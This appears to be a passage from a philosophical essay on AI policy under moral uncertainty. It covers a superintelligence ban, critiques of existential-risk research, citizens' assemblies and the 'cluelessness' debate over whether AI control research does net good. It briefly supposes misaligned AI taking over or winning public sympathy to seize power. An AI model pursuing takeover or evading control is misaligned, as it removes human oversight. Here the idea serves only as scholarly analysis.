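People from different traditions can still back the same policy for their own reasons. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed the October 2025 statement calling for a conditional ban on superintelligence. Its requirement of scientific consensus on safety resembles Aquinas's demand for due care, and its requirement of public support would appeal to anyone who values decision by consensus. Benanti's signature doesn't commit the Church, but it shows that a Catholic can support the ban without assigning scores to possible futures.

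Church leaders and AI developers also talk directly. When Leo presented the encyclical, he urged technology leaders and governments to confront AI before it weakens human relationships, critical thinking and peace (US Conference of Catholic Bishops, *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*). Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah attended the presentation at the Vatican (Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia, *Pope Leo called AI an ‘instrument of domination, exclusion and death.’*, 2026), but his presence is weak evidence that either side has changed the other's mind. In October Leo told a Vatican gathering of AI researchers that the "most urgent" challenge was to identify international institutions that would put ethical principles into practice (Newsday, *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional*, 2026). People who disagree about almost everything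 else in this debate could support that, because a ban, a short pause and a rule about testing would all need someone to enforce them.

The agreement on a ban could end if the conditions for lifting it were met, with scientists agreeing that superintelligence was safe and most of the public wanting it. A total utilitarian who had signed the statement would then probably want companies to build it. A Catholic who thinks it idolatrous to hand human responsibilities to a greater "Other" would still object, and so might a Confucian who fears that people would stop cultivating their own judgment.

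## The charge that the list of views reflects one community

Religious traditions seldom appear on the lists of moral views that AI planners consult. Some critics think this is because the people who write the lists are so alike. The best-known version of the charge came from two researchers at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes that study existential risk. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that a small group of similar people in their field defines what counts as a catastrophe, favours a few moral theories and gets much of its money from very rich donors.

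### What the critics claim

Cremer and Kemp call the field's dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach". It combines total utilitarianism, transhumanism (the view that exploring posthuman ways of living is valuable) and strong longtermism (the view that effects on the far future often matter more than anything else). They accept that many researchers hold only some of these beliefs.

Cremer and Kemp's clearest example is an early definition by Bostrom, which counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature. By that standard, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology is a catastrophe, and so is extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would group the two together. Toby Ord's definition, a threat to humanity's "long-term potential", sounds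 more neutral, but someone still has to decide what that potential is before identifying threats to it.

Cremer and Kemp report that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on risks from AI. Jaan Tallinn, the donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, co-founded Kemp's institute. Funding on this scale can narrow a debate even if no donor tells anyone what to say. Cremer and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper, and one of the disagreements was about whether funders would turn against them and their institutions. At least one grantmaker replied publicly that well-argued criticism of orthodox views counts in an applicant's favour. Even so, people who fear losing their income may keep quiet about views that funders would have tolerated.

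In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a harsher charge. They use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists want intelligent beings to spread through space in new forms. Singularitarians expect people to create superhuman intelligence fairly soon, and rationalists belong to a community that tries to reason better.

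Gebru and Torres, as summarised by Jaiswal (2025) in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, trace all seven movements to twentieth-century eugenics through transhumanism, and point out that the movements share many members and billionaire donors. *The TESCREAL Bundle* from DAIR, Gebru's research institute, adds that discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, which could do most intellectual tasks). On this account, AI companies talk about safety to avoid responsibility for systems that already harm marginalised groups.

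### The origin of a view and the origin of a list

The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* replies that an idea's origin doesn't make it false. It argues that an opponent of democracy could similarly group democracy with fascism and communism as forms of "rule of the people", then blame democracy for the crimes of the other two. The post also denies that effective altruism came from eugenics and traces it to MacAskill, Ord and Peter Singer.

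This defence works for a single view, whose merits don't depend on who holds it, but it works poorly for a list. A robustness screen is more like a poll, and a poll of one town is weak evidence about a country, however sincere the answers. Passing the screen is reassuring only if the views are different enough for one of them to reveal a serious objection.

Suppose there are twenty reasonable moral views in four families of five, and a project is wrong on every view in one family but acceptable on all the others. If a planner picks four views at random, there is a 28% chance that none comes from the family on which the project is wrong. If the planner picks all four from one randomly chosen family, the chance is 75%. Whichever method the planner uses, if none comes from that family, the planner could report that the project is acceptable on all four views.

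Cremer and Kemp make the more limited claim that an unrepresentative view could still be correct, but that relying on it alone is risky. Gebru and Torres need further evidence to show that the views themselves are wrong. Discriminatory statements by prominent members of the community are a reason to ask whose interests it overlooks, but they have no bearing on whether extinction would be bad.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan objects that Torres treats people who accept one of these ideas as if they accepted them all. The label covers both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community and wants to pause AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay will lead to deaths. Yudkowsky can't hold the philosophy Torres describes in *TESCREAL*, on which humanity must build AGI as quickly as possible while keeping it under control.

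But Brennan also concedes that the two men share assumptions that often go unstated. Both think that human minds aren't special, that AI is one of the technologies that will do most to shape the future, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. A planner who consulted only these two would hear fierce disagreement and might think it covered a wide range of views, even though neither man would ask whether anyone should settle space at all.

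The charge may also fit the field's past better than its present. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres divide the field's history into three waves and describe the first as explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian. However, in *Democratising Risk* (2024), a later book version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp still consider that approach dominant.

Another defence is that communities can specialise. Some people work on poverty and others on animals or extinction, and nobody expects each charity to represent all of humanity. This is a fair answer for donors who say they act on their own values, but it doesn't help a planner who says a project is good on every plausible view, because that is a claim about other people's values too.

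### What surveys find inside and outside the field

Effective altruists seem to favour different moral theories from other people who think about ethics. In the 2019 survey that Rethink Priorities' model parliament draws on, about 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey of philosophers, published in 2014, in which 23.6% identified with consequentialism, the broader family of views that judge acts by their results. The surveys are old and asked different questions, so the comparison is rough.

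In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. Participants also rated how strongly they felt that people need to prevent it, averaging 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. They tended to think that funding efforts to prevent extinction was more important than funding areas such as education and health care.

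The main experiment used a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Schubert and colleagues counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the difference between the second and third.

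Other participants saw one of four different versions. In the first, the victims were zebras, and in the second, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. The third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In the fourth, humanity would have a very long future, better than today in every conceivable way, if it survived. Schubert and colleagues repeated the experiment with Americans, and gave two of the versions to Oxford students and to 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows how many in each group found extinction uniquely bad.

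| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

In the original version, the gap between the British public and the people who put existential risk first is over 60 points. It falls below 20 when both groups imagine a wonderful future. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from what people have in mind and what sort of future they expect. This supports Brennan's view that the dispute between Torres and longtermists is really about facts.

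But it doesn't show that the public would agree with the field after careful thought. The last version tells people how good the future will be, which nobody knows, and the Americans in the first study expected it to be only about as good as the present. The comparison group was also small, and Schubert and colleagues chose its members because they already prioritized existential risk, so the group's answers may not be typical of effective altruists.

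A robustness screen does not account for how bad an outcome is, which makes the gap less important. Most people inside and outside the field think extinction would be bad, so most would approve of preventing it. The charge of parochialism is more serious for goals beyond survival, such as settling space or reaching technological maturity, which outsiders may regard as harmful.

But adding the public's views could also block work that most of the public wants. In the first study, 40 of the 183 Americans did not say that extinction would be bad. If the planner gave their view a veto, preventing extinction would fail the screen.

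The main experiment also left some people out, because anyone who ranked the three outcomes in a different order never got the second question. This excluded about a third of the Oxford students who saw the original version. Some of them may have thought it better for everyone to die than for a fifth of humanity to survive in a ruined world. A planner who built a list from the published percentages would miss that view.

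### How a list can favour its compilers

A planner who gives every view on a list the same weight can still produce a biased result, most simply by leaving out views that differ in kind from those listed. Under each of Coefficient Giving's four worldviews, for example, the aim is to find the grants with the best outcomes. None is based on the idea that people have a relationship with nature, or with one another, that they ought to care for. Two people may both protect a river, one because the town needs its water and the other because they think the river has worth of its own, but they will disagree once the town finds another source of water.

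AI safety has a similar divide between controlling what a system does and trying to create a system that cares about people. Supporters of both would give "alignment research" a plus, so a table would hide that they want to fund different projects. Many people favour one approach for purely practical reasons, though, so the difference isn't always a moral one.

Describing a view can also distort it. Someone may object to a company building superintelligence because they think it has no right to decide for everyone else. If a planner records this as a preference for democratic futures, the objection seems to disappear once the company promises to hold elections afterwards, even though the person who objected would still think the company had done wrong.

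Bias can also enter through the choice of interventions. Cremer and Kemp complain that Ord's book *The Precipice* treats AI as the largest existential risk of the next century but recommends research on aligned AI instead of delaying or stopping AI development. A planner who tests only research projects won't learn how a moratorium would compare. Cremer and Kemp think governments can stop a technology, and cite a 1976 convention that seems to have curtailed research on weather modification for military use. Their complaint has weakened since 2021, because tens of thousands of people have now signed a call to ban superintelligence.

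Some proposals pass only because nobody with the relevant objection helped write the list. Bostrom has argued that if a future invention let small groups destroy civilisation, states might have to monitor everyone constantly through wearable cameras and microphones. Such monitoring could pass if every view on the list gave overwhelming weight to survival, but it would fail if the list included a view that put freedom from state control first.

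Another objection is factual. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency powers had higher death tolls, even after allowing for the disaster's size and severity. People who distrust these powers may therefore notice practical risks that others miss.

Finally, someone has to decide how each view would judge each project. Suppose a planner gets this right 95% of the time for a familiar view but only 70% of the time for an unfamiliar one, and the errors are independent. If all five views on a list are familiar, the chance of getting all five right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If only one is familiar, the chance is 0.95 × 0.7⁴, or about 23%. Adding unfamiliar views without consulting anyone who holds them may therefore make the list look more diverse but its results less reliable.

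### Citizens' assemblies

Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to discuss policies for reducing risk, and a wider public to approve them. They cite research suggesting that diverse groups can solve problems better than uniform groups of more able people. This argument is most convincing when people can recognise a better answer once someone suggests it, and they often can't do that with moral questions.

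They also see democracy as a safeguard, because they think ordinary citizens are extremely unlikely to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny increase in the chance of an intergalactic utopia. This seems right, and it would help protect against the fanaticism discussed earlier. Citizens can also support demanding policies, as climate assemblies have done by recommending laws against ecocide, the large-scale destruction of nature.

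An assembly of 100 people chosen at random would almost certainly include someone who holds a given view shared by 5% of the population, since the chance of missing it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A view held by 1% would be absent 37% of the time. Assemblies would therefore be good at correcting a list that left out common views, such as those of major religions, but less reliable at finding rare ones. Giving every member a veto would be a mistake, because if 2% of the public opposed a project, there would be an 87% chance that at least one member did too.

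In one experiment with public input into AI development, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. A model trained on the resulting principles was as capable as one trained on principles written by Anthropic's staff, and showed less bias. Public input evidently needn't make a model worse. But the participants cast only about 38 votes each, so most never voted on most of the statements. They were also all American, although people everywhere use these models.

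Assemblies have their own bias, because only living people can attend. As in moral trade, everyone else depends on others to speak for them. A longtermist could fairly reply to Cremer and Kemp that an assembly leaves out nearly everyone whose interests are at stake.

### Critics and published lists

A planner could also ask a project's opponents to name the views on which it does harm. This could change even the most favourable results, such as the plus that alignment research got from all four views in the first section's table. Gebru and Torres would probably give it a minus if it helped companies build AGI. As Jaiswal explains, they think that nobody can design proper tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, and that warnings about distant catastrophes help companies evade responsibility for present harm. They want developers to build systems with a well-defined purpose.

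That minus depends partly on facts, such as whether alignment research brings AGI closer. The planner should therefore ask both opponents and supporters what evidence would change their minds. Opponents shouldn't get an automatic veto, since a determined critic can find some view that condemns almost anything. The earlier rule, which combines a credence threshold with a limit on losses, would let critics point out missing views without letting every such view stop the project.

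Publishing the list takes less work. Cremer and Kemp think Bostrom's openly transhumanist definition has one advantage over vaguer ones, because readers can see its values and reject them. A planner could likewise publish every view considered, the judgments made on behalf of each, and the reasons for each exclusion. Readers who disagreed with an exclusion could then put the view back and see whether the result changed. But a planner can't explain why they excluded a view they never thought of, so publishing works best after critics have had a chance to add to the list.

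### Can anyone compile a neutral list?

The critics wouldn't compile a neutral list either. Brennan points out that Torres has called for slowing or halting technological innovation and ending economic growth, and replies that through most of history only half of all children lived to the age of 15, compared with 96% today. If Torres compiled the list, it might underrepresent people who see growth as a moral duty, much as other lists underrepresent religious believers.

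Choosing people by lottery removes the compiler's personal preferences, but the decision to count every living adult equally, and nobody else, is itself a moral one. Ord suggests that humanity should make itself safe before taking time to reflect on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp answer that people can't wait, because they need some idea of a good future to know which dystopias to avoid on the way. Cremer and Kemp would rather study how likely extinction is separately from which futures are worth having. That should make estimates of risk less partisan, but anyone who chooses between a ban and more research still has to decide how much is worth giving up for each.

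Since no single list can be neutral, planners could use several. An AI company's staff, a random group of citizens and a group of the company's critics could each compile a list and use it to judge the same projects. The case for a project that passed all three would depend less on any one group's assumptions. Safety tests before release might be more likely to pass than alignment research, since critics who doubt that tests can make a general-purpose system safe could still welcome a test that kept a harmful product off the market.

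## Whether any AI intervention passes once long-run effects count

Planners who have settled on a list of moral views still have to work out whether each project does more good than harm on each view. Anthony DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness* that on many moral views nobody can justify an answer, because an action's consequences reach too far and we understand too few of them. Philosophers call this cluelessness, meaning that we have no justified belief about whether an action's total consequences are better or worse than an alternative's. Even someone certain of total utilitarianism would have this problem, because it doesn't come from disagreement between moral views.

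### The argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni first set out the argument, in a series of essays in 2025, for impartial altruists, who care about everyone an action affects, however distant in space or time. Some possible consequences have never occurred to them, and they understand others only vaguely, a problem he calls unawareness. "A misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers both indifferent AIs and spiteful ones, and those futures could differ enormously in value. Missing an idea can also reverse a conclusion. Someone who had never heard of the alignment problem might try to speed up superintelligence to protect humanity from other dangers.

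The argument has three premises:

1. To justify preferring one action to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no reason to expect this idealised self to rank either action higher, or to rank them equal.
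3. Our understanding is that coarse for every pair of actions.

Impartial altruism therefore doesn't justify preferring any action to any other. The second premise rules out both exact expected values and the more modest policy of always following a best guess. The earlier remedies for fanaticism don't help here. A planner who ignores tiny probabilities, for example, still has to weigh benefits and harms that are both large and fairly likely.

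Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* had already argued that the indirect effects of our actions are overwhelmingly important and inscrutable, and that this undermines many of effective altruists' priorities. DiGiovanni adds that we can't even list the outcomes we are supposed to compare.

### Does AI control research do more good than harm?

DiGiovanni's example of the problem is someone who wants to increase total welfare and is considering work on AI control, which tries to stop AI systems from doing serious harm even if their goals are bad. The research might prevent AIs from permanently disempowering humanity, and it might inspire other people to work on safety. But it might also speed up AI progress or make companies complacent about misalignment. The people it inspires might have reduced the risk more by doing something else. The research could also intensify a race that ends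 in a war with new weapons of mass destruction.

Even if the research works and humans stay in charge, some human motives are frightening, and humans might think less carefully than AIs before making their values permanent. If nobody from Earth settles space, an alien civilisation might, and its future could be better or worse than ours. DiGiovanni also mentions stranger possibilities, for example that we live in a simulation.

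He then estimates the value of four possible futures, on a scale where a future under rogue AI is worth between 0 and 1. He calls these estimates wild guesses.

| Future | Effect of the research on its probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI settles space | −2 to +1 percentage points | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent humans settle space | −0.5 to +1 points | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent humans settle space | Whatever makes the changes sum to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
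| Anything else | −2.1 to +2.6 points | −0.2 to 1.5 |

The value of the research is each change in probability multiplied by the value of that future, summed over all four. In one case, the research makes rogue AI 2 points less likely. Of those 2 points, 1 goes to benevolent humans, 0.9 to "anything else" and 0.1 to malevolent humans. Let rogue AI be worth 0.7, malevolent humans −0.2, "anything else" 0 and benevolent humans v. The total is

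−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × v + 0.009 × 0 + 0.001 × (−0.2) = 0.01v − 0.0142.

The research is worth +0.0058 if v is 2 and −0.0122 if v is 0.2. The sign changes at v = 1.42, so the research has positive value only if a future under benevolent humans is at least about twice as good as one under rogue AI. The threshold is this high because half of the probability taken from rogue AI goes to futures worth nothing or less.

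The sign of the total can also change while the values of the futures stay the same, depending on where the probability shifts. In another of DiGiovanni's cases, the research makes rogue AI 0.2 percentage points less likely. The total is +0.0010 if all of that probability shifts to benevolent humans, but −0.0003 if only a fifth does and the rest shifts to "anything else".

Anyone who is confident that benevolent humans would create a much better future than rogue AI can narrow these ranges and get a positive result. DiGiovanni claims that our evidence doesn't justify narrowing them. This is the most disputable part of the example, since he assumes control research could make rogue AI up to two points less likely or up to one point more likely. One reader said of a similar example that the backfire story was contrived, and that if people try hard to think of better ones and fail, this is evidence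 that few exist. DiGiovanni relies less on any one story than on the history of people who try to do good impartially. They keep discovering considerations that reverse their earlier conclusions, and he sees no reason to think they have found them all.

### Representors and the maximality rule

Standard decision theory assumes a person's beliefs fit a single probability distribution. Someone who thinks any exact probability would be arbitrary can instead use a representor, the set of all distributions they regard as permissible.

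Suppose a planner thinks the probability that an AI pause would help is between 45% and 65%, and can't justify anything more exact. A pause is worth +10 if it helps and −10 if it backfires. If p is the probability that it helps, its expected value is 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10, which runs from −1 to 3 across that range.

Under the maximality rule, the planner should prefer option A to option B only if A has a higher expected value on every distribution in the representor. A pause is worse than doing nothing at 45% and better at 65%, so the planner should prefer neither.

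This doesn't make the two options equally good. If they were, adding any small benefit to one would make it better than the other. Suppose the pause also brings a guaranteed benefit of 0.5, so that its value ranges from −0.5 to 3.5. It still isn't better than doing nothing on every distribution, so the comparison remains unsettled. But the pause with this benefit is better than the pause without it, even though their ranges overlap, because it is worth 0.5 more on every distribution.

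The planner could average the distributions and use 55%, which makes the pause worth +1. DiGiovanni rejects this because the weights in the average would be as arbitrary as a single probability.

### What happens to the robustness screen

An intervention whose value on a view is a range passes the screen only if the whole range is above zero. If DiGiovanni is right, no intervention meets this condition on any impartial view, so a screen that includes even one such view passes nothing.

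Alignment research got a plus from all four moral views in the first table of examples. That plus would become a question mark on the total utilitarian and downside-focused views. It might remain a plus on the person-affecting view, which covers fewer people and a shorter period. But DiGiovanni thinks the arrival of superintelligence will be so unfamiliar that we can't trust our judgment even about its near-term effects, so the person-affecting plus is doubtful too, which leaves only the duty-based one.

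If no intervention passes the screen, a planner who uses it does nothing. But doing nothing can't pass either, because stopping alignment research that is already under way is also good on some distributions and bad on others.

Even a project that did pass might not be the one to choose. Suppose project A is worth between 1 and 2, and project B between −5 and 20, depending on the distribution. Only A passes, because it is better than doing nothing on every distribution. But A isn't better than B under the maximality rule, because B is far better on some distributions. The planner therefore has a reason to choose A over doing nothing, but no impartial reason to choose it over B.

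Projects also affect each other. Suppose A has a 15% chance of hiring away the person who would have run B. Under the distribution where B is worth 20, the expected loss is 3, which is more than A is worth, so A no longer passes. AI safety groups often compete for the same few researchers, so this could happen to many of their projects.

DiGiovanni's argument applies only to impartial altruism and other far-reaching value systems, and it leaves reasons such as honesty and compassion in place. An AI company would still have a reason not to lie about its test results, and the objection to endangering eight billion people without their consent would still stand. These reasons mostly limit what people may do to others, so they are much less useful to a donor deciding whether to give to AI safety or a local hospital.

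### Is unawareness just uncertainty?

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill think unawareness poses no new problem for expected value. They argue that failing to think of a possibility can lead to a worse decision, just as not knowing which possibility is real can, and we routinely weigh options without knowing which is real. DiGiovanni replies that under ordinary uncertainty we can at least specify the outcomes we are weighing.

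One reader objected that a die can land in countless exact positions nobody has imagined, yet we still know each number has a one-in-six chance. DiGiovanni answered that a gambler cares only about the number on top, while an impartial altruist cares about the welfare of every being in the universe, and a phrase like "humans stay in charge" leaves out nearly all of that. This seems a good answer to the comparison with dice, but it doesn't show that a rough estimate of a vague outcome is worthless.

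Greaves and MacAskill also doubt that the ranges are as wide as DiGiovanni needs. They think no reasonable representor includes a distribution on which work to reduce AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni says this understates how easily such work could backfire. If Greaves and MacAskill are right, the third premise is false for at least some AI safety work, and the maximality rule would favour that work over doing nothing.

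### Does the argument prove too much?

We are also unaware of many things when we make everyday decisions. In DiGiovanni's summary, Ngo objects that we presumably aren't clueless about those decisions, so it isn't clear why we should be clueless about the impartial good. DiGiovanni answers that the difference is one of degree. Two actions become incomparable when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. In simpler problems, we understand the mechanisms better and have seen fewer reversals.

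DiGiovanni thinks people can trust that a sandwich won't kill them because they understand how food works and have eaten many sandwiches safely. Michael Dickens, who entered the competition, replied that whatever we are unaware of is by definition outside our understanding, so nobody can say there is less of it in the case of sandwiches.

DiGiovanni has the stronger argument here, because billions of safe lunches are strong evidence about the next one and nobody has comparable evidence about superintelligence. But it isn't clear where reliable judgment ends, as Jim Buhler objects in his entry. This matters for AI because the field's tasks vary so much. Checking whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent is a fairly ordinary problem, and researchers can repeat the check. DiGiovanni is concerned with questions like whether passing the check makes the next billion years better. Many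 decisions depend on questions in between, such as whether a reporting rule will reduce accidents over the next five years.

### Rules of thumb and effects that cancel out

A planner could follow rules of thumb, such as promoting peace or gathering more information, instead of estimating consequences. David Thorstad and Mogensen have defended this approach. DiGiovanni replies that a rule of thumb can't justify an impartial preference unless we have reason to think it tracks total consequences.

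The usual reason to expect broad improvements to have good long-run effects is that they have had them in the past. Tomasik, for example, imagined an altruist in 1800 who couldn't have foreseen AI but would have done well to promote peace, wisdom and good institutions, so perhaps we should do the same. DiGiovanni accepts this as weak evidence, but points out that familiar social and economic forces shaped human welfare over those two centuries, whereas AI and the settlement of space may work quite differently. Even in Tomasik's example, whether the altruist would have done well depends on whether animals count, since the same stable and prosperous societies created factory farming.

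Another reply is that the effects we can't foresee cancel out. MacAskill argues this about how any action changes who is born over the coming thousands of years. The action might lead to a tyrant's birth, but it might equally prevent one, so we can ignore both possibilities and consider what we can estimate.

That works when we have exactly the same reasons on both sides. DiGiovanni objects that we rarely do. Suppose someone who campaigns for the welfare of digital minds assumes that all unforeseen effects balance, then learns that the campaign might help a misaligned AI win public sympathy and take over. This should affect what they expect from the effects they still haven't thought of, but it is unclear by how much, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if those effects still balanced exactly.

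Robi Rahman replied that if we know which way our estimates are biased, we should correct them. DiGiovanni answered that the evidence points in several directions and doesn't settle what the overall correction should be. The argument that long-run effects cancel out therefore seems sound for births but not for AI control research, where we can name specific effects on each side and don't know which are larger.

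Others point out that we have to choose something. In Soares's example, someone with a gun to their head has to name a precise minute, and should name the best one they can. DiGiovanni accepts that the person must choose but denies that having to choose gives them an impartial reason for their choice.

A related objection is that people who treat options as incomparable can end up worse off. Someone who can't compare A with B might swap A for B, and then swap B for a slightly worse version of A. DiGiovanni replies that this assumes people should make each choice without regard to their earlier ones. That assumption is doubtful, since anyone who remembers giving up A can refuse the second swap.

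### The 2026 competition

In the summer of 2026, the organisers of the forum that had hosted Tremlett's symposium invited people to refute the argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that they received 76 essays. Macroscopic Ventures paid for the prizes, including an "outlier prize" of up to $50,000 for an exceptional entry. According to *Announcing*, the post that opened the competition, an entry could win the outlier prize with either a decisive objection or a constructive solution as promising as existing ones such as bracketing.

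The judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton. They didn't award the outlier prize, which remains open, because none of the entries had significantly changed their minds. Their decision is only weak evidence that the argument is sound. DiGiovanni was judging criticism of his own work, and he and Clifton had helped to develop bracketing, the approach that constructive entries had to match. Mogensen wasn't involved in DiGiovanni's essays but had defended a similar conclusion. One of the organisers agreed that the arrangement wasn't ideal and said he had tried to recruit other experts.

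### Ruling out options that are never best

Elliott Thornley, who won the $2,500 first prize, imagines a claim X about which we are so clueless that our representor includes probabilities below 1% and above 99%. One option saves 100 people if X is true, another saves 100 if X is false, and a third saves one person for certain. No option is worse than another on every distribution, so the maximality rule permits all three. Yet the third is never the best option, because on every distribution one of the other two saves at least 50 people in expectation.

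A coin toss between the first two options would save 50 people in expectation whatever the probability of X, so it beats saving one person on every distribution. Thornley shows that, under standard assumptions, if an option is best on no distribution, some lottery over the other options beats it. If so, DiGiovanni's conclusion is false even if his premises are true, because we can justifiably prefer some lotteries to some actions.

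Tossing a coin between two projects that fail the robustness screen can also do better than the only project that passes. Suppose control research saves 100 people if the main danger from AI is losing control of it, but causes 10 deaths if the main danger is misuse. The reverse holds for safeguards against misuse. A small project saves one person either way, so only it passes the screen. But tossing a coin between the other two saves a net (100 − 10) / 2 = 45 lives in expectation, whatever probability each danger has. The hedged portfolios described earlier beat the screen in the same way.

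Thornley advises avoiding options that are best on no distribution and picking one that is the single best on at least one, rather than choosing at random. To find the options to avoid, Thornley suggests comparing each option with its close neighbours. Careful thought could hardly show that giving exactly $5 to a charity is better than both giving $4.99 and giving $5.01, so giving $5 is probably not the best choice on any distribution.

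Clifton and Buhler worried that this test might rule out almost everything. By the same reasoning, no particular length of AI pause could be best, since nobody can say why 14 days would be better than both 13 and 15. Thornley answered that extreme options, such as giving away all your money, are easier to defend because there are similar alternatives on only one side. That would be an odd reason to favour a permanent ban or no pause at all. In Bostrom's timing model, a pause of moderate length is often best, and the exact length depends on the assumptions. The test may therefore show only that we can't identify the best length.

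Clifton was also concerned that being best on a single distribution is very weak support for an option. Working for a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one distribution but terrible on another, where the same person should leave and campaign for a pause. Thornley's rule permits both careers, so it helps mostly by discouraging half-measures.

### Preferring one option by degrees

Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, one of two joint second-prize winners, criticizes the maximality rule itself. Vinding imagines an option whose expected effect lies somewhere between adding a nanosecond of torture and preventing a lifetime of it. Under the rule, we have no reason to prefer this option to doing nothing. But if trivial evidence then eliminates the possibility of the added nanosecond, the rule requires us to prefer the option.

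Vinding proposes that preferences come in degrees. If one option is better on every distribution, we should prefer it fully. Otherwise, the degree to which we should favour A over B is

(midpoint of A's range − midpoint of B's range) / (half-width of A's range + half-width of B's range).

Let A be a programme of alignment research with a range of −2 to 10, and let B be the pause from before, with a range of −1 to 3. Suppose neither is better on every distribution. The midpoints are 4 and 1, which differ by 3, and the half-widths are 6 and 2, which add up to 8. The planner should favour the research over the pause to the degree given by dividing the difference by the sum, which is 3/8, or 0.375. Doing nothing has a value of exactly 0, so by the same formula the planner should favour the research over doing nothing to degree 4/6, or about 0.67, and the pause over doing nothing to degree 1/2.

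These results depend heavily on the ends of the ranges, which are the numbers we know least about. If the worst estimate for the research falls from −2 to −12, its midpoint drops to −1 and the formula favours the pause. The switch happens at −8. If the best and worst results that DiGiovanni gives for control research, +0.0058 and −0.0122, marked the ends of its range, the formula would favour doing nothing, to degree 0.36. He chose those cases to show that the sign can change, so they don't show that control research is harmful, but they show how easily a choice of examples could determine the answer. DiGiovanni and Clifton both doubt that anyone can say even roughly where the ranges end.

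Clifton also noticed that the formula's result can reverse when the same background consequences are added to both options. Vinding gave an example with four distributions, where the background is worth −1 on the first two and +1 on the other two.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Midpoint of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| A with background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
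| B with background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A has the higher midpoint at first, but B does once the background is included. Vinding thinks this may be acceptable, because the background changes what we should expect from each option overall. The background could be events in a distant galaxy that neither option affects, though, and it is hard to believe that a choice between alignment research and a pause should depend on those.

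Vinding thinks there may be better formulas than this one. The essay favours doing research to improve our estimates, and building up money and skilled people for later use. For AI, this might mean studying whether control research makes companies complacent before paying for much more of it. DiGiovanni objects that saving has side effects too. Money set aside can't pay for urgent work today, and a growing movement may draw unwelcome attention to powerful technology. Still, a donor who accepts any graded rule can give more to better-supported projects without being certain that they do more good than harm.

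### Setting aside what nobody can judge

*Bottom-Up Bracketing*, an essay by the pseudonymous Impartial Partially (2026), also won joint second prize. Bracketing means setting aside the effects we are clueless about and choosing on the basis of the rest. Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé (2025) proposed its two main versions. In the bottom-up version, we ask whether an action is better or worse for each person, ignore everyone for whom we can't tell, and add up the effects on the others. In the top-down version, we look for the largest groups of people for which we can tell whether the action is better overall.

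Suppose there are two distributions, and the table shows how much better option A is than option B for each of three people.

| | First distribution | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | −1 | −1 |
| Bea | 10 | −2 |
| Cal | −2 | 10 |
| Total | 7 | 7 |

A is worse for Ann on both distributions, and we can't tell whether it is better for Bea or for Cal. The bottom-up version therefore counts only Ann and favours B. The top-down version favours A, because A is better for the three together on both distributions. Impartial Partially defends the bottom-up version by arguing that reasons for altruism come from individual people, and that Ann is the only one with a clear complaint. But it is hard to accept that her loss of 1 should outweigh what is certain to be a larger gain to the group.

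Bracketing might seem to favour helping people now, because we can often say who benefits. A safeguard that stops chatbots from encouraging suicide helps some of today's users, whatever its long-run effects. The case for preventing extinction is less clear. Everyone alive has an interest in avoiding extinction, but if control research could make rogue AI either more or less likely, as in DiGiovanni's ranges, we can't tell whether the research is good for any of them. Bottom-up bracketing would then set aside everyone the research was meant to protect.

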